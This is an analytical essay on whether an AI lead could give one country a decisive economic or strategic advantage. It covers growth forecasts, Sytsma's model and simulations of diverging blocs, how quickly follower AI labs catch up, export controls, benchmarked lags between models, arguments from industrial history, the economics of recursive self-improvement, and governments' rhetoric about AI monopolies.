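Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth by much. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, AI specialists, successful forecasters and members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median member of each group expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5 per cent a year, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2 per cent or slightly less.

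The survey also asked about a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median economist expected growth of 3.5 per cent a year in that scenario. If the United States grew at that rate for 25 years and the rest of the world grew at 2 per cent, the American share of world output would rise from a quarter to about a third. That would be a big change, but the rest of the world combined would still produce about twice as much as the United States.

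The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, reports that the 69 economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance on average. Their 80 per cent range for growth in 2050 under that scenario ran from 1 to 7 per cent. Even at 7 per cent, an economy takes about ten years to double, while Davidson's argument requires it to double in a couple of years. The economists' reasons included the decades electricity and computers took to raise productivity, the time needed to build power stations and data centres, and the parts of the economy where human labour would remain a bottleneck.

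Some researchers disagree strongly. In a review cited by Karger and colleagues, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. The survey does not refute their view, because it records the beliefs of economists who have never seen an economy run by AI. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. The argument may therefore continue even as AI improves, until its effects show up in economic output.

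### The RAND model of an economic lead

Davidson leaves open how much copying it would take to stop a lead from growing. Sytsma offers a way to calculate it in the model that RAND published in February 2026. The model tracks the gaps between a leading bloc and a following bloc in technology (Δx), deployment (Δz), hardware (Δh) and income per head (Δy). All the gaps are in logarithms, so zero means equality and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much as the follower.

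Three equations give the speed at which the first three gaps change:

d(Δx)/dt = φ + λx Δx + β min(Δz, Δh)

d(Δz)/dt = ξ + ρ Δx + λz Δz − τ max(Δz − Δh, 0)

d(Δh)/dt = ψ + μ Δy + λh Δh

In words, the technology gap depends on its own size and on how much more AI the leader actually has at work, which its hardware may limit. Better technology widens the deployment gap, and a shortage of hardware holds it back. Higher income pays for more hardware. The parameters have these meanings, and Sytsma tried values in these ranges:

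| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth: negative if copying closes it, positive if better AI speeds up AI research | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | Rate at which the deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | Rate at which the hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much the leader's technology improves through use | 0 to 1 |
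| ρ | How much better technology speeds up deployment | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage limits deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much an income lead speeds up the building of hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| η | Output of one unit of AI labour compared with human labour | 1 to 16 |
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |

If λx were −0.14, copying would halve a technology gap about every five years, as long as nothing else affected the gap. The highest value of η describes an AI worker that runs day and night, about four times the hours of a human working week, and is about four times as efficient as a human.

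A fourth equation turns these gaps into a difference in income:

Δy = α Δκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

Δκ is the gap in ordinary capital per head, such as buildings and machines, and α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. If investors respond quickly to higher productivity, the capital and income gaps both soon equal Δx + Δz. If they respond slowly, the capital gap moves towards the income gap at a rate set by depreciation, which he puts at 7 to 12 per cent a year. When hardware is scarce, Δh replaces Δz in the income equation, because AI systems produce nothing without chips to run on.

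### When a lead grows by itself

In Sytsma's equations, once the head starts have ended and φ, ξ and ψ are zero, a lead is temporary if the remaining terms shrink the gaps and decisive if they widen them.

Suppose that hardware is plentiful and that λx and λz are both negative, so that each gap would close if left alone. A technology gap of 1 pushes up the deployment gap until it levels off at ρ divided by the size of λz. A deployment gap of that size then adds βρ divided by the size of λz to the growth of the technology gap, while copying subtracts the size of λx. The lead shrinks if copying subtracts more than use adds, which means that

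λx λz > βρ

The general test also requires λx + λz to be negative. λz is negative throughout Sytsma's range, so if λx is positive, the product on the left is negative and the lead always grows.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can deploy only as much AI as its chips allow. Income then pays for chips, the chips allow more deployment, and deployment improves the technology and raises income again. If ordinary capital adjusts quickly, the lead shrinks when

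λx (λh + μ) > βμ

provided that λx + λh + μ is also below zero. The derivation in Sytsma's appendix adds the condition that τ must exceed λz, but this always holds in his ranges because τ is positive and λz negative.

Three of his illustrative cases show how the tests work. In the "scaling wall" case, AI progress slows and others catch up quickly. All three λ values are −0.25, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and μ is 0.01. The lead disappears whether hardware is plentiful or scarce. With plentiful hardware, λxλz is 0.0625 and βρ is 0.005. With scarce hardware, the two sides of the test are 0.06 and 0.0005.

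In the "stable gap" case, the lead eventually shrinks, but slowly. All the λ values are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware, λxλz is 0.0225 and βρ is 0.08, so the lead grows. With scarce hardware, the left side is 0.015 and the right side is 0.010, so the lead shrinks. The leader's deployment soon outgrows its chips, and the shortage prevents it from pulling away. The difference between the two sides is then so small that the most persistent part of the gap takes about 32 years to halve, which explains why the lead looks permanent in a 20-year simulation.

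In the "development flywheel" case, all the λ values are −0.2, so copying alone would halve the technology gap about every three and a half years. AI labour is no more productive than human labour, but β and ρ are both 0.9 and μ is 0.1. With plentiful hardware, βρ is 0.81, about twenty times λxλz. With scarce hardware, the right side is 0.09 and the left side is 0.02. The lead grows in both cases, even though AI is not improving itself and the follower is copying fast, so divergence does not require an intelligence explosion. A bloc's advantage in one area would fade on its own but can still grow if its advantages in other areas keep replenishing it.

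This example assumes extremely strong feedback. With β at 0.9, a bloc with 2.7 times as much effective AI and human labour per person as its rival would improve its technology about two and a half times relative to the rival's within a year, before any copying. Sytsma acknowledges that no historical evidence supports any particular value of β or ρ. Much weaker feedback would still make the blocs diverge in this case, because with scarce hardware and μ at 0.1 the lead grows whenever β is above 0.2. But that depends on a huge investment in hardware, since Sytsma chose 0.1 to represent spending about 10 per cent of GDP, as in a wartime mobilisation. If μ were 0.01, or about 1 per cent of GDP, β would have to exceed 3.8, far beyond the range he considers.

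If hardware is plentiful, slow investment in ordinary capital delays the effect on income but does not stop the follower from falling behind, because the gaps in technology and deployment keep widening whether or not investors have built the factories to use the technology.

### What the simulations found

Because nobody knows the true parameter values, Sytsma drew each one independently from its range in the table, with every value in the range equally likely. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, after which the initial advantages faded. For each head start, he ran the model with fast and with slow capital adjustment, making 4,000 runs in total, each covering 20 years.

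The lead shrank in only about a fifth of the runs, whatever the head start, and was growing in the rest, though not always by much. Sytsma also counted the runs in which the leader's income per head reached 100 times the follower's by year 20. If the two start as equals, this requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. With fast capital adjustment, 45.8 per cent of runs reached that ratio after a three-month head start and 62.0 per cent after a two-year head start. With slow adjustment, the figures were 38.8 and 58.4 per cent. A longer head start therefore made a 100-fold gap more common, but did not make the economies more likely to diverge.

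In the diverging runs that did not reach a 100-fold gap, the leader ended up, on average, only about 30 per cent richer than the follower. The follower would be losing ground in Sytsma's technical sense, but after 20 years its people would be about as well off relative to the leader's as people in many rich countries are relative to Americans today. Whether a growing lead is "decisive" therefore depends heavily on how fast it grows.

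An intelligence explosion (a positive λx) occurred in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, or 96 per cent. Reinvestment in hardware caused the gap in 80 others, and the flywheel of deployment and learning caused it in two. The flywheel is rarely the cause because deployment normally outgrows the available chips, after which the leader's ability to buy more hardware matters most. In his companion post, Sytsma gives a median time to the 100-fold gap of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one, though some explosions led to it in only three years.

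The headline figures depend heavily on the range he chose for λx, which was −0.30 to 0.50. The lead grows whenever λx is above zero, as it will be in 62.5 per cent of random draws from that range. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would therefore have diverged whatever the other parameters were. Some 78 per cent of these reached a 100-fold gap, while only about 5 per cent of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative λx reached that gap.

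Sytsma derived the upper limit of 0.50 from a chain of estimates. AI software has recently improved as fast as if the available computing power had doubled every six months, and automated research might make that four times as fast. He assumed that half of software progress matters for the quality of a bloc's technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lasting gap after rivals have copied what they can. Both fractions are effectively guesses. If only a tenth of the speed-up lasted, the upper limit would be about 0.2, and 40 per cent of draws would be positive instead of 62.5 per cent.

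A 50 per cent share of runs therefore means that half of the combinations in Sytsma's chosen ranges produce the result, not that the result has a 50 per cent chance of happening. The simulations are better evidence about which factors matter. In this model, a 100-fold gap within 20 years is hard to produce unless better AI speeds up AI research faster than rivals can copy the results.

### What a follower could do, and when

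Sytsma then took the runs that had reached a 100-fold gap and let the follower respond from the moment when the leader's income first passed five times the follower's. "Full-stack denial" combines tight controls on advanced chips with measures that make it harder for the leader to expand its hardware. The medium version cuts β and μ by a fifth, raises τ by 40 per cent, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through procurement rules and technical standards. The medium version lowers β by a tenth, ρ by a fifth and λz by 0.02. For both policies, the changes are half as large in the weak version and one and a half times as large in the strong version.

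The table gives the percentage of runs in which the response kept the gap below 100-fold until year 20.

| Response | Intelligence explosion | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Yes | 3.0 | 6.2 | 11.5 |
| Full-stack denial | No | 30.1 | 67.5 | 92.8 |
| Ecosystem containment | Yes | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Ecosystem containment | No | 9.6 | 14.5 | 19.3 |

Strong denial usually worked when the leader's advantage came from hardware and deployment, but rarely against an intelligence explosion. When it failed, it delayed the 100-fold gap by about seven years without an explosion and by little more than one year with one. Part of the difference is due to the size of the policies. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, so if λx starts at 0.25, it stays well above zero and the lead keeps growing. A policy that stopped the leader's research would do better, but Sytsma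 did not model one. The figures for runs without an explosion rest on only about 80 cases.

Acting earlier helped most against an intelligence explosion. In that case, strong denial succeeded about a quarter of the time if the follower began when the gap was small, compared with 11.5 per cent at a fivefold gap. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than strength, and that a government which waits for proof may wait too long. That conclusion fits the explosion cases better than the others. Without an explosion, strong denial worked almost as often after a moderate delay, and at a fivefold gap it worked three times as often as weak denial.

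A follower may not be able to carry out these policies. It would need control over something the leader could not quickly replace, such as a step in chipmaking, or enough influence over other countries to keep the leader out of their markets. By the time the leader is five times richer, it can outbid the follower for both. But if the follower responds early, it may not yet know whether the lead will grow or fade, and blockading a country whose lead would have faded anyway could start an unnecessary conflict.

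Sytsma argues in his post that China might gain a decisive advantage without having the best models, because it is good at building infrastructure and deploying technology at scale. If so, US export controls that keep China from the frontier might be necessary but not sufficient. The simulations give this only modest support, since so few runs reached a 100-fold gap by that route, but a country doesn't need to be 100 times richer than its rival to have a serious advantage.

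### The limits of the model

The main version of the model treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, so a shortage of people never limits the gains from adding more AI. Many of the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey would dispute this. In an appendix, Sytsma allows for imperfect substitution and finds that extra AI adds less to output while people still do much of the work, which weakens the feedback. This weakening fades as AI takes over more of the economy. The need for human labour might therefore delay a decisive advantage without preventing one, although the follower could use the extra time to catch up.

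The equations also keep the same parameters however large the gap becomes, although in practice a follower that is far behind has more to copy and more reason to copy it. Sytsma notes that if copying became stronger as the gap widened, a lead that grows without limit in the model would instead level off at some large size. The model also leaves out alliances, third countries and most trade, all of which are central to Davidson's argument. A follower that allied with other countries could form the larger bloc, and a leader that sold its AI abroad might make both sides richer while helping its rivals catch up.

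The model assumes that the leader never loses control of its AI and that nobody misuses it. This assumption matters most in the runs with an intelligence explosion, which produce nearly all the extreme gaps. If Katzke and Futerman are right about the dangers of very fast progress, the conditions that give the leader its greatest advantage in the simulations might also leave it unable to use that advantage.

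Sytsma says he models income, not military or political power. A country with 100 times its rival's income per head could pay for almost any weapon, but it would still have to overcome the rival's nuclear deterrent.

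## How quickly rivals catch up

Davidson's argument and Sytsma's model both depend on how fast followers copy the leader, but neither author had good measurements of this. Independent testers now provide some by regularly comparing American models with Chinese ones, and closed models with open-weight ones. In most of their results, the followers are three to ten months behind. The value of a lead that long is harder to judge, and depends partly on how much AI has begun to speed up AI research.

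### Channels of catch-up

Published research is the oldest way for rivals to learn from the leader. In a 2017 paper, Google researchers described the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and companies everywhere have built on it. Researchers who change employers also bring unpublished knowledge, such as which experiments failed.

A rival can also work out a method once it knows that one exists. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares this to runners breaking the four-minute mile after the first had done it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, several other developers had reasoning models within months. DeepSeek seems to have trained its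 version, R1, with about a tenth of the computing power used for o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

These channels also help the leaders, who read the followers' papers and hire their staff. The leaders also pay more. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The essay therefore argues that copying methods probably could not make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

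Distillation favours the follower more clearly. A developer has a stronger model answer many questions, then trains its own model on the answers. Its model gains some of the stronger model's ability, even if the developer doesn't know how the stronger model was built. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), while about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into a smaller model.

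Larger student models keep more of the original model's ability after distillation. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Distillation can bring a follower close to the leader but is a poor way to overtake it. It does not replace the long trial-and-error training that good reasoning usually requires, and it works only while the leader lets outsiders use its best models.

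Stealing a model's trained parameters would be faster than any of these, because the thief would have the finished model at once. But the thief would still need chips to run it, and staff and data to build the next one. Open-weight releases give everybody finished models legally. Many of the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, so American companies get a good deal of Chinese work this way. Developers could also release fewer open-weight models at any time. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek released R1, while Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards them.

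### What slows the followers down

Compute is the main obstacle to catching up. According to Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance (the computing power of large groups of AI chips) in May 2025, and China had about 15 per cent. These shares are based on where the chips are located, so they are a poor guide to who uses them, and a Chinese company can rent chips abroad. The gap in spending between individual companies is wider. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the maker of the GLM models, combined.

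Most research compute goes on experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only a tenth of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs. A follower that learned the leader's finished recipe could skip many of the failed attempts. But MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final training, which suggests that they are not getting finished recipes. Even with a perfect recipe, a new training run might take three months, and the leader would keep improving its models during that time.

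A company with a tenth of the compute can be only months behind because the whole field moves very fast. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, each year better algorithms cut the compute required for a given level of capability to about a third, and developers increase the compute in their training runs four- or fivefold. Together these raise "effective compute" by a factor of about 13 a year. At that pace, a tenfold shortage of compute amounts to a lag of ten to eleven months. If distillation and copying offset a factor of three, the lag falls to between five and six months, which is close to what testers have found. This calculation is rough, and other estimates of algorithmic progress run as high as tenfold a year.

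The United States has tried to preserve the compute gap with export controls. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and has revised the rules several times since. The Netherlands keeps ASML's most advanced machines out of China. The controls limit Chinese developers' compute but don't stop ideas from crossing the border, so they take effect slowly. Companies can keep using old chips, smuggle new ones or rent them through foreign data centres. The controls also give Chinese chipmakers a protected market, which may shorten the American lead in the long run.

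Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of American export controls on chips and because China cannot quickly expand its own chip production. American companies are also building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said that the gap may be widening. The controls would matter more if AI systems did most of the research, since the number of chips would then determine how many AI researchers a country could run.

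Secrecy works faster but is expensive. A company that keeps its best model to itself, or sells it only to chosen customers, makes distillation much harder. It also gives up income that could pay for the next model, though a government or patient investors could make up the difference. Because outsiders can test only the models they can access, a secretive leader may be further ahead than published measurements show.

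### The measured gaps

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two government bodies run their own tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) covered a wider range of skills in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai is Zhipu's new name. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its work on the subject, includes newer results.

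| Source and date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight and closed models, general index | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and American models, general index | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
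| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models | 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models, cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

*How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) describes the usual method of measuring a lag, which is to take the follower's score on its release date and find the first date on which any closed model had scored as high. By that method, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because it matched GPT-5.4. But it scored 51 on the index used, and the best closed model by then scored 60. The lag compares GLM-5.2 with past models and does not show how long its makers will need to reach 60.

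The same is true of the four-month figure. Epoch AI puts the accompanying gap in scores at 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The scores are also imprecise. The uncertainty range was 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6, a leading Chinese open-weight model in April 2026, and 155 to 166 for GPT-5.5.

The measured gap between leaders and followers depends heavily on the test. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75 per cent and GPT-5.5 at 81. On PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or accidentally train it on the answers, so public results probably make followers look closer than they are. People's preferences also make the gap look small. Stanford HAI (2026) reports ratings based on human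 votes, in which Anthropic's best model led Alibaba's by 54 points in March. Under the Elo formula behind such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58 per cent of the time.

It is not clear whether the gap is shrinking. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* reports that an open model took over a year to match GPT-4, whereas R1 arrived four months after the first version of o1. AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and a shorter one in 2026. Epoch AI's figure for the general lag rose slightly over roughly the same period, and its October figure for cyber skills is at the upper end of AISI's range. These lags are far smaller than the technological gap between Europe and its colonies, though rivals are still some way from parity.

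### A simulated attack on a company network

One test shows how short a company's lead can be, and why a country's may last longer. AISI's "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. By May a model from another American company, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had done so too, making it the second to complete one of AISI's multi-step simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

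Anthropic was therefore alone for a few weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, so it must have done most of the training before it could learn from Mythos Preview's result. The two companies probably reached the same point independently, with similar methods and plenty of chips. OpenAI's catching up did not affect the American lead over China.

GLM-5.2, released in June, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI also warned that its figure of a four-to-seven-month lag does not predict when an open-weight model will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent in CAISI's testing and GLM-5.2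 scored 21 per cent. The news site The Decoder reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 later beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models.

A follower can do damage without catching up. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 each. Lower prices also help followers. One long run at AISI's simulation cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the weaker model for the price of one with the stronger. However, the simulation has no active defenders, and a well-guarded network would be harder for all of these models.

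### Ding's case for diffusion

If rivals can get nearly the same models within a year, how states use the models may matter more than who had them first. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the historical case for this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the decisive technologies are general-purpose ones, which many industries can use and which keep improving. They raise a country's productivity only after spreading through its whole economy, which takes decades, so the country that gains most is the one with enough ordinary engineers and technicians to put the technology to work. Ding rejects the view that a state rises by dominating a new industry and collecting the profits while it has a monopoly.

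Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. In the first, he stresses the spread of machinery across many trades, whereas other histories often stress Britain's cotton mills. France had excellent scientists and engineers, but Britain had more mechanics who could install and adapt machines. In the second, Germany led the world in chemicals, yet the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American factories, and the many mechanical engineers that American universities trained. In the late twentieth century, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, Ding argues, because American businesses adopted computers more widely and American universities produced more people who could program them.

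The theory implies that a lead of a few months in AI matters little. It also gives reason to doubt that China's emphasis on adoption gives it the advantage, because Ding has argued elsewhere that China is worse at spreading new technology through its economy than at inventing it. Recent evidence on firms is consistent with his view that diffusion is slow. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

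Ding's theory is based on only three cases, and each has other explanations. The United States had a much larger population than Britain and abundant natural resources. Japan's property and stock market bubble burst in the early 1990s, and its population was ageing. The theory also concerns economic power, so it does not rule out the kind of sudden military breakthrough that Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

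The most serious objection is that AGI might spread without the engineers. In all of Ding's cases, people had to learn the new technology before it could spread. An AI system that could do an engineer's work might install itself, at least in office jobs, and copies of it could train the remaining staff. The leader could also refuse to sell it, or sell only a weaker version. Diffusion would then depend much more on chips and electricity, and less on education. The delays that the economists in Karger and colleagues' study expect, such as the time needed to build power stations, would still apply.

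### Kokotajlo's case for a modest lead

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, drew nearly the opposite lesson from industrial history in his 2019 essay *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage*. He granted that AI progress might be gradual and spread across many projects, like the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. But he thought that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. One can imagine the German army of 1939 facing the armies of 1910. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the equivalent of a 30-year lead is between about four months and three years. The lags in Epoch AI's index are at the bottom of that range.

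This argument assumes that copying does not speed up along with invention. If it did, leads would shrink as progress accelerated, perhaps from months to days. Kokotajlo has since conceded a big mistake in the original essay, and the argument now depends mainly on how quickly ideas leak.

He expects fewer leaks once AI does the research. Thousands of people now know parts of how the leading models work, and they talk to friends and change jobs. AI researchers would do neither unless someone let them. A company could then restrict its most valuable methods to a few trusted people and a secured data centre while making discoveries faster. The leader would accumulate ideas faster than they leaked.

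But once research is automated, a spy who copied the AI model would gain the researchers as well as their latest results. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo and several colleagues, Chinese spies steal a leading American model, but China remains behind because it has less compute to run it on. The size of the compute gap therefore matters at least as much as secrecy. The comparison with 1939 also omits nuclear weapons, which today's followers have and the armies of 1910 did not. And Germany in 1939 had already built its tanks and aircraft, while an AI developer with four months of extra ideas would still have to turn them into weapons.

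### Whether AI research by AI would stretch the gap

The case for an unbridgeable gap is strongest if AI can accelerate its own development without help from extra people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this "self-sustaining acceleration" and give a test for it:

r × a × b > 1

Here r is the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve for each 1 per cent of growth in research effort. The other two terms are a, how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and b, how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. If the product of r, a and b is below 1, each round of improvement leads to a proportionally smaller one, and the acceleration fades.

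The paper measures capability on Epoch AI's index, where b is about 6.5, so doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. The test is met if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive, but the best current estimate is about 9 per cent.

A return to research of about 1 reproduces this threshold. At that return, research effort must double every time efficiency doubles to keep progress steady, because new ideas get harder to find. At 15 per cent a point, better AI supplies roughly the whole doubling. At 9 per cent, it raises research effort by about half, and the company has to provide the rest with more staff and chips. In this model, a product of 0.6 would still eventually make algorithmic progress two and a half times as fast as it would be with the same outside inputs and no feedback. For now, the need for outside inputs favours whoever can keep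 adding chips.

The 9 per cent figure is a rough calculation from reports of how much AI helps engineers, and those reports differ widely. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's staff put it at about four times with Mythos Preview. The estimate has been rising. A July note by two of the paper's co-authors (METR 2026) said that none of the evidence for bottlenecks was overwhelming and that nobody could rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

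The developers' own figures show growing use of AI in their work. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced. Spending measures how much the researchers used AI, but not how much they gained from it. Anthropic says that Claude now writes the great majority of its code, and its engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but The Decoder reports that human review of that code has become the bottleneck.

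Outside tests have produced less impressive results. METR set six models to speed up the training of a small language model, where human volunteers had already achieved a 33-fold improvement. Each model could spend up to $10,000, while the human labour for each further 1 per cent improvement was estimated to cost $2,500. The Decoder reports that the models made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit. They may make the easy improvements very quickly but leave the harder ones as difficult for people as before.

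An acceleration could also stop early. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI improves only one of them, eliminating that half would at most double overall efficiency. AI may also improve more at algorithm research, where it can check its own results, than at business or war. The leader would then be far ahead on research benchmarks but have a much smaller lead in the abilities that would help it dominate a rival.

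Suppose the acceleration does not stop, and a leader four months ahead starts doing research ten times faster. Before the follower reaches the same point, the leader makes progress that would have taken 40 months at the old pace. If the follower then speeds up by the same amount, it is still four months behind, but that gap now represents far more progress. With a fifth as many chips, the follower would run fewer AI researchers and probably fall further behind. It could recover if the leader hit a ceiling, sold access to its new models or had them stolen. Otherwise, the outcome would resemble the runaway cases in Sytsma's simulations.

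Segal thinks countries such as India, Japan and South Korea would never catch up if AI could rapidly improve itself but still needed enormous amounts of energy and capital. China starts much closer, and its government could respond within those four months by concentrating the country's chips in one project or attacking the leader's data centres. The leader would have to use its new knowledge in the same period, but the sensor networks and missile defences it would need against a nuclear power currently take years to build.

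## Why governments that are behind argue against a monopoly

A country that is months behind in AI and short of chips can argue that nobody should win while it keeps trying to catch up. Arguing costs less than catching up. A small calculation shows how far self-interest alone would lead a government to make that argument.

Suppose a government values its own monopoly at 100 points, access shared among the major powers at 60, and a rival's monopoly at 0. If every race ends with one monopolist, a government with a chance p of winning can expect 100p points from racing, so it prefers sharing whenever p is below 60 per cent. Now add a 30 per cent chance that the race ends in a disaster for everybody, which is also worth 0. A government with an 80 per cent chance of winning if there is no disaster can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 100 = 56 points from racing, so even this favourite does better by sharing.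 It would prefer racing only if that chance were above about 86 per cent.

The values are illustrative, and modest changes can reverse the result. If the government found its rival's monopoly tolerable, valuing it at 30 points, and there were no risk of disaster, it would race whenever its chance of winning exceeded 43 per cent. If shared access also carried a 10 per cent risk of disaster, it would be worth 54 points, and the favourite would race. But a favourite that considered disaster far worse than losing, at −100 points, would expect only 26 points from the race.

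The value of sharing also depends on whether the agreement lasts, since a rival might cheat and end up with the monopoly. The favourite expects 56 points from racing, so it should sign only if it is at least 93 per cent confident that the agreement will hold. A government with a 20 per cent chance of winning expects only 14 points from racing, so it should sign if it is even 24 per cent confident. Governments that are behind can therefore welcome vague agreements that the leader has good reason to distrust.

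When a government that is behind in AI argues against a monopoly, that is weak evidence of its principles, because a purely selfish government in its position would argue the same thing. The argument may still be right. But how a government acts when it would lose something by sharing is much better evidence of what it believes.

Governments use the word "monopoly" for several different complaints. Some fear that a state with sole control of the best AI might coerce everyone else. Some fear depending on a foreign supplier that could cut off a system their banks or hospitals need. Poorer countries often want a larger share of the income from AI, and many governments want an equal say in the rules, including the values that models pass on to their users. A remedy for one complaint may not address another. A country that can download a model and run it on its own machines is less dependent,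 but it still has to buy the chips. A seat in an international organisation gives a country a say in the rules but doesn't protect it from a new weapon.

### Russia's narrowing objection

In 2017 Putin objected to anyone having a monopoly on AI. In May 2019, according to Rambler's *Путин указал России путь к мировому господству*, he told a meeting on AI that whoever secured a monopoly in the field would become ruler of the world. He had earlier said this of whoever led the field, and a monopoly is much harder to achieve than a lead. He also said that Russia should compete for leadership, or at least secure its own "technological sovereignty", meaning control over the technology it relies on. He called this essential for defence, the economy and the quality of life.

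In November 2023, Putin called the "monopolistic dominance of such foreign technology in Russia" unacceptable, according to TASS's *West's monopoly on AI 'dangerous'*. The Associated Press (2023) reported that he objected particularly to systems trained on Western material. This complaint is narrower than his 2017 one because it concerns who supplies Russians with AI rather than who has the most capable AI in the world. A monopoly inside Russia for Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that develops the GigaChat models, would satisfy it.

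Since then Putin has mostly talked about sovereignty. In April 2026 he called for Russian models that were globally competitive and as sovereign as possible, developed entirely by Russian companies, according to TASS's *Putin calls for developing domestic competitive AI models*. He added that anything Russia took from its partners must not endanger its security or defence, Interfax's *Путин заявил, что российские модели ИИ должны быть конкурентоспособными и суверенными* reports. A month later he claimed that Russia was one of three countries with a chance of building sovereign AI, and offered to share its work with the other members of the Eurasian Economic Union, according to TV Centre's *Путин оценил позиции России в развитии ИИ*.

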